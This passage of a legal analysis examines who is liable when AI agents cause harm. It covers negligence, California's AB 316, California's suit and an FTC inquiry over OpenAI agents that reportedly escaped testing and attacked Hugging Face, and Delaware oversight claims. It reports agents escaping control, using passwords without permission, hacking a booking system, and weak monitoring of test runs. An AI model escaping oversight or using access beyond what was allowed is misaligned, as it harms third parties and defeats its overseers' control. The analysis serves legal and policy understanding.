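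Some relationships already create a wider duty. For example, Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt reasonable care in what it told him about fares because he was its customer. The travel seller in act (c) has no such relationship with the rival whose fares its AI agent read. The rival would have a stronger claim if the AI agent had damaged its booking system, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the AI agent only read the fares, the rival might lose because the seller owed it no duty of care, however careless the seller was.

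### Selection, instruction and supervision

Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. For example, a trucking company could be liable for harm caused by a driver it hired without checking for a license. Unlike respondeat superior, this rule can apply even when the driver was acting outside the scope of employment.

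Section 7.05 does not literally cover software, because software is not a legal agent. Courts in several states also require the employee to have committed a tort, which an AI agent cannot do. But a victim does not need section 7.05, because ordinary negligence covers careless use of tools. Section 213 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) dealt with workers and tools together, covering unclear orders, poor supervision, and the use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work. Sending out a crane with a worn cable is careless for much the same reason as sending out an untrained operator.

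Herbosch considers a deployer generally negligent if it picks an AI agent clearly unsuited to its task. For example, the travel seller might have let software sign contracts when its developer had tested it only for answering customers' questions. The duty continues after the purchase, so a deployer may also be careless if it keeps using an AI agent after repeated warnings. "Get the lowest price" is also a poor instruction for an AI agent that can open every file in the company, unless something else limits what it may do.

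A person supervising an AI agent may review every action, only the unusual ones, or just the monthly totals, and may or may not examine the agent's reasons. Herbosch expects more care from deployers that understand an agent's limits, but would relax the standard slightly for people who watch it do routine work, since people who see too many warnings stop paying attention. This is a good reason to excuse a tired reviewer, but a weaker one to excuse a company that chose to rely on a person approving four hundred actions a day.

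### What the company should have foreseen

The company will probably argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI agent did. Herbosch answers that negligence law requires only the general type of harm to be foreseeable. A shop that leaves its floor wet should expect somebody to fall, even if it could not have predicted who would fall or what they would be carrying. Likewise, the seller could not have known which password its AI agent would find or whose system it would enter, but it could have foreseen that software with access to passwords might use one without permission.

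Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described as "the AI agent does something harmful", but a description detailed enough to include the name of the file would rule out almost all of them. A sensible test is to ask why a careful company would have taken the missing precaution. Companies restrict access to passwords to prevent unauthorized logins, so an unauthorized login is the type of harm that the seller should have guarded against.

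Herbosch's argument depends partly on AI systems having specific tasks, which make their likely harms easy to identify. For example, a diagnostic tool may misread a scan, and a self-driving car may crash. An AI agent that can run code, send messages and log in to websites can cause harm in many more ways, and Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy could make even the type of harm unpredictable.

Public reports of incidents make that defense harder to use. Besides the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, Meta had announced a serious one by late August 2026, according to LawAI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a more ordinary case from Australia, in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. After that case, a deployer may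 find it harder to dismiss the other failures by arguing that they happened in tests and that its own AI agent only handles refunds.

A court judges a company by what it should have known when it acted, so the seller could more plausibly claim ignorance for a login in March 2026 than for one in September. Baker McKenzie also cites guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners that companies should give AI agents only the access they need. The guidance is not binding, but a jury could treat ignoring it as evidence of carelessness.

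A company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that weather broadcasts had predicted. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The seller therefore cannot rely solely on evidence that other travel companies also left passwords in shared files.

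The seller's own records may be more damaging than any news report, especially if one of the three warnings to its compliance team was about passwords.

### How much care is enough

A company does not have to take every possible precaution. Courts often explain the limit with United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947). In January 1944, the barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep the barge afloat.

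Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving the barge unattended was careless if the burden of preventing the accident (B) was less than its probability (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose the travel seller's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of an intrusion that would cost others $2 million. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss, or $100,000 a year. The seller considers restricting the agent's access to passwords, and then also having a person approve every action.

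| Precaution | Cost per year | Yearly chance of intrusion | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to passwords | $40,000 | Falls from 5% to 1% | $80,000 | Yes |
| Add human approval of every action | $600,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | $16,000 | No |

Restricting access reduces the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. This saves twice what the restriction costs, so the seller is careless if it omits it. Human approval would reduce the remaining expected loss from $20,000 to $4,000 but would cost $600,000, so the seller does not have to add it unless an intrusion could cost more than $75 million, as it might if the AI agent controlled a power grid.

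The rival's lawyer would look for a precaution between the two. If having a person approve only logins to other companies' systems might achieve the same reduction from 1% to 0.2% for $10,000 a year, then omitting that check would be careless. A victim therefore has a stronger argument if it identifies a specific, inexpensive precaution that the seller omitted than if it argues only that nobody supervised the agent.

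Nobody will know these probabilities exactly, but a rough estimate may be enough. Spending $40,000 to restrict access is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $2 million intrusion by more than two percentage points. Judges usually instruct juries on reasonable care without giving them a formula, but the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the same factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it.

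### Proving that the precaution would have helped

The victim must also show that the harm would, more likely than not, have been avoided if the company had been careful. Herbosch points out that even a well-designed and well-trained AI agent sometimes makes harmful errors, so an error does not prove that carelessness caused it.

The seller's figures help the rival on this point. Restricting access would have prevented four out of five intrusions, so there is an 80% chance it would have prevented this one. The log could strengthen the proof by showing that the password came from a file the restriction would have blocked access to.

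Some careless companies will escape liability at this stage. Suppose a $10,000 precaution would have lowered the chance of an intrusion from 5% to 3%, saving an expected $40,000. The company was careless to omit it, but the precaution would have prevented only two out of five intrusions, so without other evidence the victim loses. In medical cases, some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, and Herbosch would extend that approach to AI.

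Victims may also struggle to learn what the company did wrong, because the company holds the records. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent on proof that its model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help Hugging Face more than it would help a customer who received a slightly wrong quotation.

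### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, quoted here from FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The section expressly allows other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and whether someone else was partly at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude such evidence, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defenses. The same analysis found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by blaming the AI, and cited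 Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt.

The statute matters most for causation. Baker McKenzie reads it as squarely ruling out the argument that an AI agent's choice breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the damage. A company might otherwise have argued this because a court may find the link broken when a second person deliberately does something harmful.

If the rival sued in California, the seller could not defend itself by arguing that the AI agent decided on its own to use the password. It could still argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, that restricting access would not have prevented it, or that the rival's own security was poor. The barred defense may be hard to separate from the foreseeability argument, because expert testimony that the model behaves unpredictably supports both. A judge may therefore have to tell the jury how it can use that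 testimony.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls AB 316's prohibition on that defense "narrow but targeted". The law does not create a duty of care or make a careful company liable. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to prove every element of the claim.

### When everyone was careful

After the seller restricts access to passwords, a 1% annual chance of a $2 million intrusion remains. Because the seller has taken every reasonable precaution, the victims bear that loss under negligence, an average of $20,000 a year, whereas the seller would pay it under strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

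Strict liability would not make the seller buy the $600,000 approval system, because paying for the occasional intrusion is cheaper. But it could affect whether the seller uses the AI agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the seller $15,000 a year after all its costs, including the restriction, while others lose $20,000 a year from intrusions. Under negligence, the seller would keep using the agent because it doesn't pay for those losses. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for them, so it would lose $5,000 a year and stop using the agent.

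US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because its developers describe their safeguards as imperfect. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like, and companies would have a stronger reason to improve their safeguards. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm. It also generally excludes activities in common use, so it is unlikely to cover an AI agent that books hotel rooms.

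Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for most harm their AI agents cause, because victims often cannot protect themselves and developers can improve the product. Exceptions would apply where a well-informed deployer chose to take the risk, or where the agent brings large benefits to the public. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, under a standard that becomes stricter the more they know.

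Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard for developers as well. A medical chatbot may save many lives and occasionally suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If its developer had to pay for every resulting death but received only a small part of the value of the lives saved, it might withdraw the chatbot. Insurance may not solve the problem, because the uses of a general-purpose model are too varied for anyone to foresee all the risks. Herbosch recognizes the same problem but would spread some of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies, so that victims do not bear it alone.

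The argument about public benefits is much stronger for a medical chatbot than for the travel seller's AI agent. The seller and its paying customers receive nearly all the benefits of the agent, and the rival receives none. The rival therefore has a good fairness argument for strict liability, but little support in existing doctrine.

Liability can also discourage companies from voluntarily looking for problems, for example by reviewing their own test runs, as Anthropic did. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits makes developers less willing to investigate and disclose such risks, and therefore wants regulation before harm occurs as well as liability afterwards.

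Courts will probably stay with negligence for now. Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) favors different rules for different kinds of harm, and ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses compensation funds that would pay victims quickly without determining fault.

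### Dividing the loss with the developer

A deployer that has harmed someone will often blame the developer. Developers have their own duties to build reliable software and to explain how to use it safely. Herbosch thinks a deployer's carelessness is unlikely to excuse the developer, because carelessness that enables someone else's carelessness can itself be a tort.

Product liability gives some victims another claim against the developer. Courts usually recognize three kinds of defect:

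- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a faulty sensor. The seller of the product is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect exists, under the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their omission left the product not reasonably safe.

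Most harmful decisions by AI agents would raise questions about the agent's design, so the victim would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it.

Product liability has other limits besides excluding purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The doctrine also generally requires a company to have sold or distributed the product, which OpenAI had not done when its AI agents escaped from an internal test. Negligence could still apply in that case.

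A clear warning can move responsibility from the developer to the deployer. If the developer told the travel seller never to let the AI agent access stored passwords, and the seller ignored the warning, the seller will have trouble blaming the developer. If the developer instead advertised the agent as safe to use with all company files, the seller has a much better argument.

When both companies are at fault, a jury can divide responsibility between them. Suppose the AI agent damages the rival's booking system, the court accepts this as property damage, and the jury assigns 75% of a $2 million loss to the seller and 25% to the developer. In some states, the rival can collect the full $2 million from the seller, which must then try to recover $500,000 from the developer. In others, the rival has to collect each company's share separately.

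The contract between the two companies may change who finally pays. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes, often at a year's fees. If the travel seller pays $120,000 a year and the cap covers all claims between the companies, the seller can recover at most $120,000 of the $500,000. An indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover certain losses of the other, may protect either company. If it requires the seller to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the seller's use of the AI agent, the seller could end up paying the developer's share as well. Many courts, however, enforce a promise to cover someone else's negligence only if the wording is clear.

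An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it has no money. A deployer that builds its AI agent on a free, downloadable model may have no indemnity, because the licenses for such models typically disclaim liability. The deployer should include that risk when estimating what the model will cost.

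## Government cases over AI agents that attacked other companies

A private victim who sues for negligence must show that the company owed it a duty of care and that the law compensates its kind of loss. Government lawyers can sue over dangerous or misleading business conduct even if the government lost nothing. California brought such a suit against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also investigating.

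### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it. Both are Delaware corporations, according to a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT by the Florida Attorney General. The California complaint also lists "DOES 1-100" as defendants, placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later, which could include individual managers.

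California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but leaves some off during experiments. The state says the company had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its AI agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

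OpenAI's technical report partly supports the last allegation, since it describes several warnings before the attack. The parties are more likely to disagree about whether OpenAI should have understood those warnings at the time. They also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to California, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published account, the company made the connection itself and informed Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of the attack days after it ended.

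California's complaint alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous and robust monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

California further alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The legal importance of this gap depends on what counts as a loss of control and on how OpenAI presented the 27. An AI agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that takes over a server might both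 count. The list was misleading if OpenAI called it complete, but it may have been accurate if OpenAI described the 27 as the most serious cases or the ones it had finished investigating.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

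Smalley reports that OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem all the major AI developers have found. The company says that since the attack it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. It also says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

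Other developers' incidents may affect what a judge considers normal in the industry, but they do not excuse OpenAI's. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge could still find the usual practice inadequate, as the court did with the tugboats that had no radios.

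### Why the state does not need a guilty AI agent

California's case concerns what people at OpenAI did. They switched safeguards off, chose the test environment, continued testing after warnings, and told the public about their precautions. The case does not depend on whether an AI agent can trespass, or on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. Bonta made a similar point at a press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

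The state's main claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business conduct, and the state can win by proving any one of the three.

Conduct is "unlawful" under this part of the statute if it violates some other law, so the state may still have to prove intent. If California relied on its hacking statute, for instance, it would have to prove the knowledge that the hacking statute requires.

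"Fraudulent" has a much wider meaning here than in an ordinary fraud case. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI knew it was false or that anyone relied on it.

California courts disagree about the test for "unfair" conduct. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy in existing legislation or borrow the FTC's federal test. Under the weighing test, OpenAI could argue that switching off safeguards is useful because it shows how dangerous a model might be. California could accept that and still argue that OpenAI should have evaluated the model in a more secure environment, to get the same information with less risk to outsiders.

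In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court described liability under this law as strict, because a company can violate it without meaning to injure anyone. Intent still affects the size of the penalty. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta saying OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product". Proof of that would probably increase the penalty.

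AB 316, the California statute that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, may not apply directly, since it covers harm to "the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is the state. Even without the statute, that defense would be weak under the state's theory, because if the models were known to be unpredictable, their autonomy was a reason for OpenAI to watch them more closely.

### Whether a failed test is a business practice

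OpenAI could argue that an internal experiment that went wrong is not a business practice. The company sold nothing to Hugging Face, and no customer was using the models.

This objection would have been stronger before 1992. In *Van de Kamp v. Texaco* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a single merger was not a "practice", a word that implied repeated conduct. The legislature then changed the wording to "act or practice", so one event can now be enough. California also alleges many incidents and a continuing way of running tests. The tests are also hard to separate from the business, because OpenAI tests models to sell them.

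The attack's connection to the people the law usually protects is less clear. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI in the test, and the attack did not harm OpenAI's customers. This matters less for the claim about misleading statements, because OpenAI made those statements to its users and the public.

OpenAI might reply that safety reports are not advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) about press releases and letters defending working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court held that these could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. OpenAI's statements about how it monitors its models fit that description fairly well.

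California would still have to prove that particular statements were misleading. A promise of "robust" monitoring is vague enough that OpenAI could defend it. A statement that staff watched every test continuously would be much easier to disprove, especially if the company's records showed that nobody reviewed an alert. The deception claim is probably the state's best, but its strength depends on exactly what OpenAI said and when.

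### Whether public nuisance fits

A nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property. Under California law, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. A factory whose smoke fills a town is a typical example. Public officials can ask a court for abatement, meaning an order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

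Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the attack itself was on private servers, which makes the argument harder to sustain. The Restatement (Second) of Torts distinguishes rights the public shares, such as the use of a road, from rights each person has individually, such as the right not to be defrauded. A company's right to keep intruders out of its computers looks like an individual right, and it does not become a shared one merely because every company has it.

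In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The court rejected their argument that the inside of a private home involves no public right, and treated housing as a community resource comparable to water and electricity. California could make the same argument about the internet services that hospitals, banks and governments depend on.

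*ConAgra* also shows that public nuisance may require some knowledge. The court held the paint companies liable because they actually knew the paint was dangerous. For California, proving that OpenAI knew of the danger is easier than proving that it intended to break into a computer. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the complaint says go back nearly a decade, would help, but general warnings do not prove that OpenAI knew this test environment was unsafe.

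California also has to show that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous, because abatement deals with a nuisance that still exists and the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. The state does not have to wait for another attack, since courts have long treated explosives stored in a city as a public nuisance before they explode. OpenAI can answer that it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring. Evidence that these changes worked would weaken the request for abatement more than the request for penalties over past conduct.

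Courts outside California have resisted using public nuisance as a general remedy for dangerous business activity. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it feared that nuisance law would have no limits. The decision does not bind California courts, which have been more receptive to nuisance claims, but the same concern applies to cases over AI agents. If releasing or testing any software that might attack others were a public nuisance, judges would be supervising much of the software industry.

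### What California could win

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties, restitution of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. It is not seeking damages for Hugging Face.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 for each defendant, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation:

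- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum for the two defendants is $400,000.
- If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack is one violation, the maximum is $88 million.
- If each misleading statement to a consumer is one violation, the maximum could be higher still.

California courts have counted statements this way. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 for each of a very large number of communications. OpenAI could therefore owe more in penalties for how it described its safety tests than for the tests themselves. A judge will decide both liability and penalties, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in these cases.

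Restitution is less promising, since OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. The state might seek refunds for customers who subscribed because of misleading safety claims, though those customers would be hard to identify. Profits are also hard to measure, because the test earned nothing directly and the revenue from a later model reflects far more than one experiment.

For OpenAI, the court order may matter more than the money, but it would have to be specific enough to follow. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security program, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to use "adequate safeguards" when testing AI agents would have the same defect. A judge could instead require specific ways of separating test systems from the internet, or set a deadline for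 reporting incidents, but such details may be out of date within a year.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column for privacy professionals. It reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. An investigation is not an accusation, and the FTC may close this one without bringing a case. Because METR is a nonprofit and section 5 of the FTC Act mostly covers for-profit companies, METR may matter mainly as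 a source of information.

Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. It could have trouble proving materiality in OpenAI's case, because someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how the company isolates its test computers, though a business that gives OpenAI's software access to its files probably would care a good deal.

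Under section 5, a practice is unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court held that a company can be liable for harm caused by hackers if its poor security made that harm foreseeable. Hackers had broken into the hotel group's computers three times and stolen the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The court rejected Wyndham's objection that the hackers, not the company, had caused the harm. The argument for liability seems at least as strong when the harm comes from AI agents that the company itself started.

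The injury at Hugging Face was much less clear. The intruders opened only five customer datasets, and there was no reported fraud. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the attack, but the FTC would have to show that it harmed them substantially, or that the same practices were likely to cause substantial harm elsewhere. The case would be stronger if the intruders had accessed a database of health records.

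The FTC also has weaker remedies than California. It generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a company's first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of going directly to federal court for refunds under another part of the Act. Most FTC cases end in an order, often lasting 20 years. Breaking the order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

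### Ferguson on tools and audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that he would consider new powers only if existing consumer protection and product liability law proved inadequate. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson also criticized companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

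Ferguson's comparison agrees with the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, but it leaves out the difficult part of the OpenAI case, which is that nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The closer comparison is with someone who starts a powerful tool and fails to control it. The outcome then depends on foreseeability and care, as it did in *Wyndham*.

Two years earlier, Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, had dissented from the agency's settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer merely because customers might misuse a general-purpose product. The FTC canceled the Rytr order in late 2025, after he became chairman.

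The two positions can be reconciled, because Ferguson had objected to liability for speculative harm by other people. Rytr's customers chose whether to write fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the AI agents itself, and they did break into another company. Together, his views would put more responsibility on deployers than on developers that only sell a general-purpose model. They would also make it hard for the FTC to act on a risky test before anyone is hurt. His insistence on substantial injury in Rytr's case may also help OpenAI, because the Hugging Face attack appears to have caused little harm to consumers.

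Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which suggests that FTC investigators will ask for records of who authorized a task, what permissions the AI agent had and which limits applied. A company without such records will find it harder to show that it acted carefully. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that the remark creates a de facto federal standard requiring companies to keep these records in tamper-proof logs. That reads too much into one remark, because a chairman's speech is not a rule and no court has to follow it.

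The FTC may also be able to enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A company that breaks a public promise to take a precaution may be deceiving its customers, even if the promise was voluntary. However, enforcement may lead companies to promise less.

### A private suit over the same kind of conduct

Private plaintiffs have also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and news reports of other incidents. The reported incidents include an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, unauthorized access to an Australian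 government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

None of the four groups was a victim of those attacks, and they are seeking a court order, not damages. Hugging Face said soon after the break-in that it would not sue for the time being.

Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair conduct, which this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and money to counter a threat to its mission, but not by spending them on the lawsuit itself. The groups will therefore have to show that they spent resources responding to the developers' conduct outside the lawsuit.

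The groups are also making a broader argument than Bonta. California objects to how OpenAI tested its models, while the groups say that no reliable method exists for controlling such systems and that the developers "must be stopped". A judge can order a company to fix a test environment without deciding whether anyone should build advanced AI, so the groups' claim would be harder to grant, even if their fears are justified.

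### The travel seller and the regulators

The same laws could apply to the travel seller even without a break-in. Suppose its AI agent made the false refund promise in act (a) to 300 Californians, and each lost $100. They would lose $30,000 in total, and few would bother to sue. California could seek up to $750,000 in penalties if the judge counted each promise as a violation, and the state would not have to prove that anyone at the seller intended to mislead customers.

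The FTC is less likely to pursue the login in act (c) because reading a rival's fares did not injure consumers. The rival could sue under California's law if it lost money or property, perhaps by paying someone to investigate the login. But that law does not let private plaintiffs recover damages, so the rival might win only an order requiring the seller to stop.

The seller's own marketing could make its position worse. If its website promised that a person reviewed everything its AI agent did, a regulator could check that promise against the log. The three warnings to the compliance team would matter too, because California judges consider how persistent and willful the violations were when they set a penalty.

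## How a Delaware oversight claim works

When a company pays a fine or damages, its shareholders bear the loss, though they usually had no part in the wrongdoing. An oversight claim can shift that loss to directors or officers whose bad-faith failure to oversee the company led to it. The leading cases concern ice cream, aircraft and coal mines, and none involves an AI agent.

A single judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery hears these claims without a jury. William Allen, who gave the claim its modern form while he headed the court, called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Most suits end before the shareholder can question a witness.

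### From Graham to Stone v. Ritter

In Graham v. Allis-Chalmers (1963), shareholders sued the directors of an electrical equipment maker after its employees fixed prices with competitors and the company pleaded guilty. The shareholders argued that the directors should have had a system for catching such crimes. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the directors could trust the company's more than 30,000 employees until something gave cause for suspicion, and had no duty before then to set up "a corporate system of espionage".

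Under that rule, a board could protect itself by learning very little. Allen narrowed the rule in In re Caremark (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients to it, which federal law prohibits, and the case cost it about $250 million. Allen only had to decide whether to approve a settlement of the shareholders' suit, and he thought their claims were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate information and reporting system, because a board cannot supervise a company without information about it.

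Allen added that directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reprints his reasoning that a demanding test probably benefits shareholders because it makes capable people more willing to join boards.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won, because the bank had a reporting system and nothing had warned them that it was failing. The court described two forms of the claim:

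- The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

In either form, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The court therefore treated an oversight failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in the company's interest, rather than the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and decide carefully.

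### Why carelessness is not enough

A director is liable on an oversight claim only for acting in bad faith, not for carelessness or gross negligence. Suppose a dairy's directors receive a report that its cooling system breaks food safety rules. A director who skims the report and misses the problem is careless. One who approves another year's use of the system after glancing at the first page may be grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to reckless. A director who understands that the dairy is breaking the law and decides to do nothing acts in bad faith.

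Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explained that directors are not liable if they believed they were reasonably performing their duties, even if their efforts were flawed. Delaware judges require a shareholder to show that the directors actually knew about a violation, not just that they should have known. They do so partly because a warning buried in a long report looks much more obvious after an accident than before.

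Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring their duties, so judges must infer bad faith from the directors' conduct. The inference is strongest when the board made no attempt to learn about an essential risk or did nothing after a warning that no honest director could have overlooked.

### Boards with no reporting system

Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company had to recall its products and stop production. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside safety auditor and managers who regularly reported to the board on operations.

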